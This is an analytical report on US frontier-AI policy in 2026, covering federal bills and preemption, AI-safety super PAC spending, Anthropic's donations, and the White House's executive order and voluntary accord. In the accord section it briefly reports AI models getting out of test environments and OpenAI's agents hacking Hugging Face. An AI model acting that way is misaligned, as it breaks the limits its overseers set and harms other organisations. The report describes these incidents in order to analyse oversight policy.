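The Alliance for Secure AI wanted Congress to act on catastrophic risk without taking away states' power to regulate AI. On 16 September it signed a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), setting out the minimum its signatories would expect from a federal law. They wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards, independent evaluations of advanced models to be mandatory, and federal rules to be a floor that states could exceed.

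The letter also shows how much the coalition's position on catastrophic risk had changed. Its 2025 letter on the moratorium had barely mentioned the subject. In September 2026, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter that described the risks of advanced AI as "catastrophic and plausibly existential" in its second paragraph. Signing a letter takes little effort, but these groups could have defended state laws without adopting that language.

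LawAI's Bullock agreed that Congress should not pass the draft as written and called it "net-negative". But he considered it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, and wanted critics to help fix it or offer a serious alternative. He argued that without a law, the executive branch would keep improvising, as it had in June when it used export controls against an Anthropic model.

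Above all, he wanted to limit preemption to the subjects that the federal rules covered. He also wanted a clear penalty for companies that ignored an auditor's findings, and better protection for whistleblowers. The draft protected employees who reported a violation of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law, and much of frontier AI development is legal. Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the audit and whistleblower provisions.

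### Leicht's criticism and the case for waiting

Anton Leicht, who had warned in 2025 against safety groups backing broad state AI bills, liked the draft. In *The Flood*, he argued that the campaign had punished a legislator who was willing to bargain. Some members of Congress may care deeply about frontier AI safety but disagree with advocates about copyright, privacy or regulating technology in general. Leicht thought that after watching what happened to Trahan, they might expect any new proposal to earn them "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". He also attributed the campaign partly to safety funding being concentrated in a few organizations.

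By Leicht's account, the opponents had two reasons for their strategy. They expected better terms later, because states would keep passing laws and voters would care more about AI. They had also committed themselves to allies among child-safety groups, unions and populists, who had no reason to give up state laws in return for rules on catastrophic risk. Advocates who accepted such a deal could have lost the coalition that defeated the moratorium. Leicht considered both reasons sensible, but he thought the safety movement had become too dependent on a single bet.

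He conceded that the draft would probably never have passed anyway, which means opposing it did little immediate harm. His stronger claim, that the opposition deterred other politicians from coming forward, is almost impossible to check. Trahan herself was not deterred. She introduced a revised bill in July and revised it again in November.

Anyone deciding whether to accept the trade had to compare the draft compromise's chances of passing with those of a later bill. If an advocate thinks a later law would reduce the risk by twice as much, then, leaving aside harm done in the meantime, the advocate should wait only if that law is more than half as likely to pass. If the compromise has a 20% chance, for example, the later law needs more than a 10% chance. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a year or two should set this threshold higher, because the later law might arrive too late.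 An advocate who agrees with Leicht that the compromise had almost no chance gives up very little by waiting.

### From the draft to the December bills

The same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, seven weeks after the draft. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it barred states only from imposing new transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk from frontier AI, and it expressly preserved state laws protecting minors. The bill was close to the narrow exchange Bullock had asked for. In the endorsements collected by Trahan's office, he called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced.

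The bill also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power missing from the draft's summary. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only if the secretary found that the danger continued. The deadline for reporting most incidents fell from 15 days to 72 hours.

But the July bill was worse for the states in one respect, because its preemption had no expiry date. The sponsors had also dropped the whistleblower protections. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that employees could still report incidents through a channel open to the public, but "they just can't keep their job afterward". It considered the whistleblower section the draft's best-thought-out provision, whereas Bullock had thought it added little to state law.

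Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed some of the changes. In its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson objected that preemption would start immediately while the market for auditors would take years to develop. He also disliked letting companies decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it. The bill accepted a company's precautions if they reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for its expected benefits to outweigh that risk, so a company that expected its model to cure diseases could tolerate a great deal of risk.

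Congress did not act on the FRONTIER Act in the following months, and the bill was still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

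In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model even harder.

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a third measure, the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three on 4 December. The table combines its findings with the sponsors' summaries of the earlier versions.

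| Proposal | State laws | Who checks the models or companies | Federal safety standards | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | No regulation of model development for three years | Licensed private auditors | Minimum requirements for companies' published frameworks | Attorneys general can ask a court for an injunction |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | No new duties in three areas, with no expiry date | Licensed private auditors | Minimum requirements for companies' frameworks | Emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary |
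| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Stronger state laws survive | Independent organizations | None that are binding | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Stronger state laws survive | Independent organizations | Models need approval before release | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws survive | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards | Commerce Secretary can block release |

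In six months, preemption of stronger state laws had disappeared from all three main bills. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Trahan's revision, however, has no binding federal safety standards. Even her earlier versions regulated only what companies put in their safety frameworks, not how safe a model must be. Her bill therefore brought no progress for advocates who wanted the federal government to set a minimum level of model safety.

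The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed others. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require people to oversee AI research, a requirement that could amount to a ban on fully automating it. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

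Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to make their own rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Nine months earlier, the White House had pressed Utah's leaders to drop a much milder AI bill.

### What the two sides can claim

Those who refused the trade correctly predicted that the terms would improve. By December, the SAFE AI Act met all three demands in their September letter, and Trahan's revision met their demand on state laws, though not the one for binding standards. It is less clear that their campaign produced this result. Incidents at the AI companies over the summer made strict rules easier to defend, and would have done so without any advertising in Massachusetts. But the opponents' strategy was to wait for public concern to grow, so the incidents support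 their judgment even if the opponents played no part in causing them.

People who preferred to bargain can argue that a bill needs a first draft before anyone can improve it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said he had backed the first draft in order to develop a better bill, and he credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with helping. Between June and July, the bill's preemption became much narrower and it gained emergency powers for the government. LawAI had asked for narrower preemption and engaged with the details. ARI had also criticized the draft, so pressure as well as advice may have contributed to the changes.

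The better terms also had fewer Republican backers. Obernolte had not formally sponsored Trahan's revised bill, although she said they were still talking. Maloy was the only Republican behind any of the three December proposals, whereas the July bill had three Republican backers. A bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Removing preemption satisfied the advocates' allies, but preemption was the main thing Obernolte had wanted from the deal.

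The timetables slightly favor the compromisers. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Congress passed it in June 2027, its main rules would begin in December 2028. The July bill gave officials 180 days to write its first regulations, although companies might have waited much longer for competent auditors. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois remained in place, and states could still pass stronger ones.

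## Election spending by AI safety advocates, 2026

Every House seat and about a third of Senate seats were up for election in November 2026, so the future of the frontier AI bills depended partly on who won. AI safety advocates spent tens of millions of dollars on these campaigns, mainly because technology investors had announced they would spend even more.

### The two networks

The investors' network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. Its core is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. That committee funds two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tallies campaign filings,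 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

The network copied Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge sum, punishing candidates who want regulations the industry dislikes, and giving money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and Congress then passed a major bill on stablecoins, a type of digital currency.

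Election spending can influence legislators without changing many election results. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians" (Rogelberg, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, 2026). Legislators who see a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI law may decide not to sponsor one. Safety advocates wanted to show them that sponsors would get help.

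AI safety advocates set up a network called Public First a few months after its rival, Leading the Future, launched. Two former members of Congress lead Public First: Brad Carson, a Democrat who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, and it has three super PACs, one for each party and one bipartisan. Carson promised in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards".

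The networks disagree less than their advertisements suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some guardrails, including protections for children. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that it opposes state laws. Carson said that if the federal government found a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". They mostly disagree about how much the federal government should do before it preempts state laws.

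### What the filings show and leave out

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, but 501(c)(4) nonprofits don't have to name theirs publicly. When one of these nonprofits gives to a super PAC, the filing may show only the nonprofit's name. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that Public First Action gave nearly $10 million in the second quarter of 2026 to its Democratic super PAC, which was spending heavily on one New York candidate at the time. Voters there could not tell from the filings who had originally given the money.

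Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the super PAC also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

The networks announced much larger sums than they reported in their filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but the large donations in its filings for that year total only about $50 million. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in February 2026. The rest may have been pledges, or gifts to the nonprofit.

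The table uses Citation Needed's totals for both networks, along with the networks' own fundraising claims and CNBC's count of primary results.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money it says it raised | $125 million by the end of 2025 | Over $80 million by the end of June 2026 |
| Super PAC receipts in the tally | $80.8 million | $12.9 million |
| Spending for or against candidates | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races, as of October |
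| Share spent supporting Republicans | 50% | 28% |
| Largest sum in one race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $13.2 million for Alex Bores |
| Primary results for candidates it supported, to early July | 25 won, 1 lost | 10 won, 1 lost |

Citation Needed's *Public First* shows the network spending more than it received, apparently because the receipts leave out the nearly $10 million from Public First Action.

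### New York's 12th district

More than half of Public First's spending went to one primary in Manhattan. One of the candidates, state assemblymember Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting rules and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for a stronger one.

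Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against Bores by 19 February, when Public First was just starting to spend $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Both sides spent far more over the next four months. Rogelberg put the final totals at $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, counting other safety-minded super PACs as well as Public First.

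Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblymember, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had chosen him as his successor, and Hochul and other leading Democrats had endorsed him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him. Bores might well have lost even if neither network had spent anything.

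Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to stop Bores, and the winner also supported regulation. But if the group mainly wanted to frighten other legislators, Bores's defeat matters more to it than Lasher's opinions. A state legislator watching the race could have concluded either that an AI bill brings $8 million in attacks or that it brings $19 million in support. Bores thought the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

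The spending did not make AI a leading issue for most voters. In a survey of more than 6,000 people, Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked 29th out of 39. If few people choose a candidate because of AI, even large sums spent on behalf of a candidate who favors regulating it will have a limited effect.

### The November results

After the New York primary, both networks spent much less on contested races. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to competitive general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

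The main exception was the Senate race between Republican Darline Graham and Democrat Annie Andrews, which Andrews won. Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham, whom Andrews nicknamed "Data Center Darline". The network finished with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First had mixed results. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that the group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman from Colorado, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. It also spent $960,000 to help the Republican Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but Marques lost in November.

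Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. Voters also rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is strong evidence that people disliked data centers but much weaker evidence about whether they feared losing control of AI. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", which overstates what the election showed about AI safety.

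A super PAC can get a record as impressive as either network's in the primaries by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. For example, Fairshake's spokesman said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. The overall percentage was high because it counted a small donation to a safe incumbent the same as heavy spending on a close race.

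Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 25 of 26 primaries, and those backed by Public First won 10 of 11. These records are probably also weak evidence of the groups' influence because, as Kovacevich said, AI super PACs usually support incumbents and incumbents usually win. White published no similar breakdown for either AI network, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to these wins.

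Spending in safe seats can still earn goodwill. Public First spent about $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who later helped propose the SAFE AI Act. The network may have chosen her because she already agreed with it, so her role in the bill isn't evidence that the money changed her mind. But helping one Republican who is willing to work on a strict bill may be worth more to safety advocates than winning slightly more close races.

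### One large fund or many small ones

In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht predicted that safety advocates would soon have much more money and would spend it badly. He expected employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich as the companies went public, and many of them to want to influence AI policy. But they would find only a few safety groups with experienced political staff, so most of their money would go to the same few organizations, with the same allies and strategy.

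He expected this to provoke opponents. If AI safety is associated with only two or three organizations, industry donors can easily identify them, raise money against them and turn every race they enter into a fight about AI, even without spending as much. He said such fights were already scaring politicians away, and that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI.

Concentration would also limit which politicians safety donors could reach. A left-wing populist might want to talk about AI risk but refuse help from anyone connected to an AI company. An unconventional conservative might listen to a safety donor, but not one from the Democratic establishment. Donors also disagree about whether it is safer to keep the most powerful models inside the labs or release them gradually to the public. Leicht wanted many separate super PACs, each with its own donors and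 arguments, and accepted that they would sometimes oppose one another.

His case rests partly on diminishing returns. He thought that a moderate sum can get a politician to care about AI safety and find a suitable way to talk about it, but that getting that politician elected against serious opposition costs vastly more. In his view, donors should therefore do the cheaper work with politicians across the political spectrum before they fund any hard-fought election.

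There is a reasonable case for one coordinated effort. Its supporters expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and think no Democrat can win a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so they would rather put all their money behind a strategy that keeps those allies. They could also argue that without Public First, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation for ending the careers of people who regulate AI. A dozen small super PACs might not have been able to respond in time to a multimillion-dollar attack.

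The New York race partly supports both arguments. Leading the Future was attacking Bores before Public First spent anything there, so concentrated safety money did not start the fight. It may have escalated the fight, as Leicht feared, and the return on $19 million was poor. But if Public First had stayed out, other legislators would have seen the industry attack Bores with little response.

The Colorado race was closer to what Leicht wanted. Besides Public First's spending against Evans, Rutinel had received $977,000 in the primary from You Can Push Back, a super PAC focused on AI regulation and funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen. White mentions no money from Leading the Future in that contest. In North Carolina, Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC founded by Democratic organizers with support from tech workers, spent $612,000 against a Republican whom Leading the Future had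 helped in her primary, and she lost. The two races show that safety donors had more than one group to fund, although Public First was still by far the largest. They are not evidence that smaller funds work better, because both Democrats won in a good year for their party.

### Taking money from an AI company

Public First's best-known donor is Anthropic, one of the companies it wants the government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. According to Anthropic (2026), Public First Action may use both gifts only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections.

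Public First Action could easily have kept to this condition. By its own figures, it had raised more than $60 million from other donors by the end of June, far more than the network had spent on candidates. But the condition limits the group's election spending less than it seems to. If Anthropic pays for education that the group would have done anyway, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. A 501(c)(4) also cannot make elections its main activity, so a larger education budget allows it to campaign more.

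Anthropic's staff can give without this condition. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC in May, and five other employees gave about $2.2 million between 8 and 22 June, shortly before the New York primary. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had also donated to Public First Action. In April, Anthropic formed a conventional PAC, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) notes that federal law limits each employee's contribution to $5,000 a year.

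Safety advocates have few sources of money for elections. Charitable foundations, which supply most of the field's grants, cannot legally fund election campaigns. Individuals and companies can, and many of the wealthy people with a strong interest in AI safety work at AI companies. They may give because they know the technology well and are frightened by it, but they also own shares in companies whose value depends on regulation.

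Critics say that Anthropic supports policies that would help its business. Anthropic denies this and argues that effective rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". The rules it proposed in July would let governments slow or block the release of dangerous models, which could cost Anthropic a great deal. But a company can accept costly rules because they hurt its rivals more. The federal bill Anthropic circulated in October was also much weaker than the leading alternative.

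Anthropic's money makes Public First look less independent, whatever the company's motives. After his victory, Lasher mocked "the two big AI companies" and told them, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". He thus treated a safety campaign as one company's side in a commercial dispute, although he agreed with most of what it wanted. Because Carson heads both Public First Action and ARI, opponents can also use Anthropic's gifts to question ARI's advertisements against Trahan, even if Anthropic had nothing to do with them.

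Public First Action could answer some of this criticism by naming its other donors. Anthropic announced its own gifts, but the sources of about three-quarters of the money the group had raised by the end of June remain mostly unknown. Like the Secure AI Project, the group asks AI companies to be transparent while keeping most of its own donors secret. To prove that it is independent of Anthropic, the group would still have to be willing to oppose the company publicly when Anthropic wants weaker rules than the group does.

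## The White House's change on AI risk, April to December 2026

Anthropic, Public First's best-known donor, was in a legal fight with the Trump administration when it announced its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. It said Mythos could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Officials who had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in 2025 began to discuss reviewing models before release. In September, Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, though he still opposed federal AI legislation.

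### The alarm over Mythos

Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, such as banks and large technology companies, because it feared hackers would use the model against critical infrastructure. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

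The government wanted to use Mythos as well as contain it. In early May, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Some officials were helping agencies get Mythos while others were phasing out Anthropic's models because the company had refused to change its Pentagon contract to allow "all lawful use" of its technology.

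Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job of director of CAISI, the federal testing center, after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). On 5 May CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Days later its staff had to take down the web page and got no explanation, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

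### An order withdrawn and revived

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that month that new models might go through a process "just like an FDA drug", meaning government approval before sale. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, quickly played this down. Hassett then said that nobody wanted "a giant new bureaucracy". The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies were also competing to run the tests, which Commerce wanted to keep at CAISI.

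Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which companies could submit their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing while technology executives were traveling to the ceremony. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had each called Trump to object. Sacks feared that voluntary tests would work like a licensing system and that a later president could easily make them compulsory. Earlier that week he had reportedly told officials that he would not oppose the order.

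Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, revived the order, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Trump signed it on 2 June without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets the NSA director use a classified test to decide which models have hacking abilities advanced enough to need special handling. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize any mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

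Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* called the order a "watershed moment", although the order covered only hacking and did not specify what would happen if a model proved too dangerous. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described "little appetite to regulate" and noted that the leading developers already had testing agreements with CAISI. Judged by its text alone, the order fits CSIS's description better.

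But officials soon went well beyond the text. In June a government directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Sacks warned publicly against abandoning the 2025 strategy. The government had ruled out licensing but was now deciding, without published rules, when companies could release particular models. Safety advocates had wanted someone to be able to hold back a dangerous model, but this power depended on officials' discretion. Platformer had already warned that officials might use reviews to block models they considered "woke" or to extract favors from companies.

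The voluntary framework that the order called for did not settle this. Officials presented it to the leading companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it. They made this public complaint in the polite language of accommodation, opening with thanks to the administration for its efforts and mentioning keeping the lead over China. They also warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture". The signatories included Demand Progress and Public Citizen, which had fought the moratorium on state AI laws, and the R Street Institute, where Adam Thierer had proposed it.

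### What the accord requires

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which their models had got out of test environments. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

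- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the reports.

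The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they would have minimum internal standards in place and would "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

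The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". A company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor risks only embarrassment, and may avoid even that because the published terms do not require it to release the auditor's findings. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives auditors the same incentive to be lenient that Bullock had feared in Illinois. Unlike in Illinois, no state law backs the audit.

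### A first step or a substitute for law

The accord's supporters presented it as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start" when speaking to reporters, and the text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) had similarly argued that the June order built the "scaffolding" for mandatory reviews, even though it ruled them out. Dean Ball, who had written most of the AI Action Plan, agreed, but saw this as a reason to oppose the order.

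The accord also addresses a gap in the June order, which missed powerful models that companies use only in-house. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted by Transformer, wanted officials to know more about such models. He pointed out that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. The accord calls for companies to monitor models during training as well as deployment, so the checks should start earlier. But the reports go to the company's board, not to the government.

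Critics doubted that promises could replace law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a stopgap and quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who said that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Trump said the companies had done "tremendous self-policing". On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the attack on Hugging Face, which is a fairly strong argument against relying on internal teams alone.

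The accord also falls short of the minimum that the Alliance for Secure AI and its partners had set out two weeks earlier for a federal law. It sets no binding standards and requires no evaluations, although it leaves state laws and lawsuits alone. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose lawyers had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, was by then helping to bring a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Hiscott and Hendrycks reported the accord and the launch of Team Human's campaign for an international slowdown in the same newsletter, which suggests that the Center for AI Safety did not think the accord was enough.

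Another complaint was that officials were still worrying about the wrong risks. The June order dealt only with hacking, and Transformer argued that the government would soon need something similar for biological weapons. The accord added biological and chemical threats, and alignment. In December, however, the White House described monitoring alignment as a way to stop models from getting into digital systems unexpectedly. People who fear superintelligence would also want to know whether the controls will work on much more capable systems and when a company must stop training, but the accord does not address either question. Still, an AI agent that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is a small case of loss of control, which the government's 2025 list of "demonstrable risks" had not mentioned.

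### Amodei's call to slow down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) on 12 September, 17 days before the accord. He wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks "has time to keep up". In June, Anthropic had said only that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause". Amodei thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He did not call for a halt and said progress would "still seem fast". He warned that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian governments.

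Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably. Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that bound every company equally could help the leader stay ahead. That is a good reason for somebody other than Amodei to set the pace, but it doesn't mean he is wrong about the danger.

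At the White House, Amodei said that AI had "very real risks" and that everyone needed to work together to "win safely". Bensinger had previously criticized him for sounding milder in front of officials than his beliefs seemed to warrant. This time, though, Amodei had published a blunter statement of his views less than three weeks earlier, where any official could read it.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment while continuing smaller-scale research. He also proposed principles for AI legislation. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

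People who defend working with AI companies can still take some encouragement from Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run. The protesters who marched on the company in March had asked it to promise to pause once every other lab agreed, and it delayed the run without waiting for the others. Opponents can reply that Anthropic chose the delay and is free to end it, and that nobody outside the company can make it use the time well. Amodei, its chief executive, seems to accept part of this argument, since he wants legislation. But the company's support for legislation did not yet match his alarm, because the federal bill it had circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

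### Four explanations for the change

Both sides of the dispute among advocates had reason to claim the White House's change as their own success. Transformer credited neither and argued that the models' abilities "mattered more than anything". The dates fit this explanation well. On 7 April the White House was still getting Tennessee legislators to weaken an AI safety bill. By early May it was discussing federal reviews of new models, and the obvious new development was Mythos. The summer's incidents also came before the accord. But Mythos was just as capable on 21 May, when Trump withdrew the order, as on 2 June, when he signed it, so its abilities are a better explanation of why officials took up the subject than of what they decided.

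Advice from insiders could explain more of the detail. Ball called the June order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in the administration, and Whittlestone had advised advocates to prepare for a moment when political interest rose. When that moment came, CAISI already had testing agreements in place, which is probably the best evidence for accommodation in this episode. Yet the order gave the main decision to the NSA and only required officials to consult the Commerce Department. The three officials credited with reviving the order did not come from AI safety groups. Advocates may have influenced them, since private advice leaves few records, but this does not appear in any of the accounts.

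Opponents of the safety advocates had the clearest success in using personal access to decision-makers. It apparently took Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg a few telephone calls to stop an order that several agencies had spent weeks negotiating. This supports the claim that such access matters a great deal, and suggests that safety advocates had less of it than their opponents did.

There is also good evidence for public pressure as an explanation, though the timing does not fit neatly. In the week of 18 May, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a letter organized by the conservative group Humans First, asking the president to test and approve powerful models before release. Trump withdrew the order within days. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79% of Republican voters favored government safety tests before release and 87% wanted the government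 to be able to block models that threatened national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, but even a much less favorable poll would have found a majority. Trump then signed an order that expressly avoided requiring approval, the stronger of the letter's two demands.

Elections may have influenced the White House more than any letter did. CSIS thought the administration had recognized it needed to show some action, and the accord came five weeks before the midterms. But officials were still setting deadlines a month after their party lost control of Congress, so they were probably not acting only for voters. Nothing published shows what Trump thought the public wanted.

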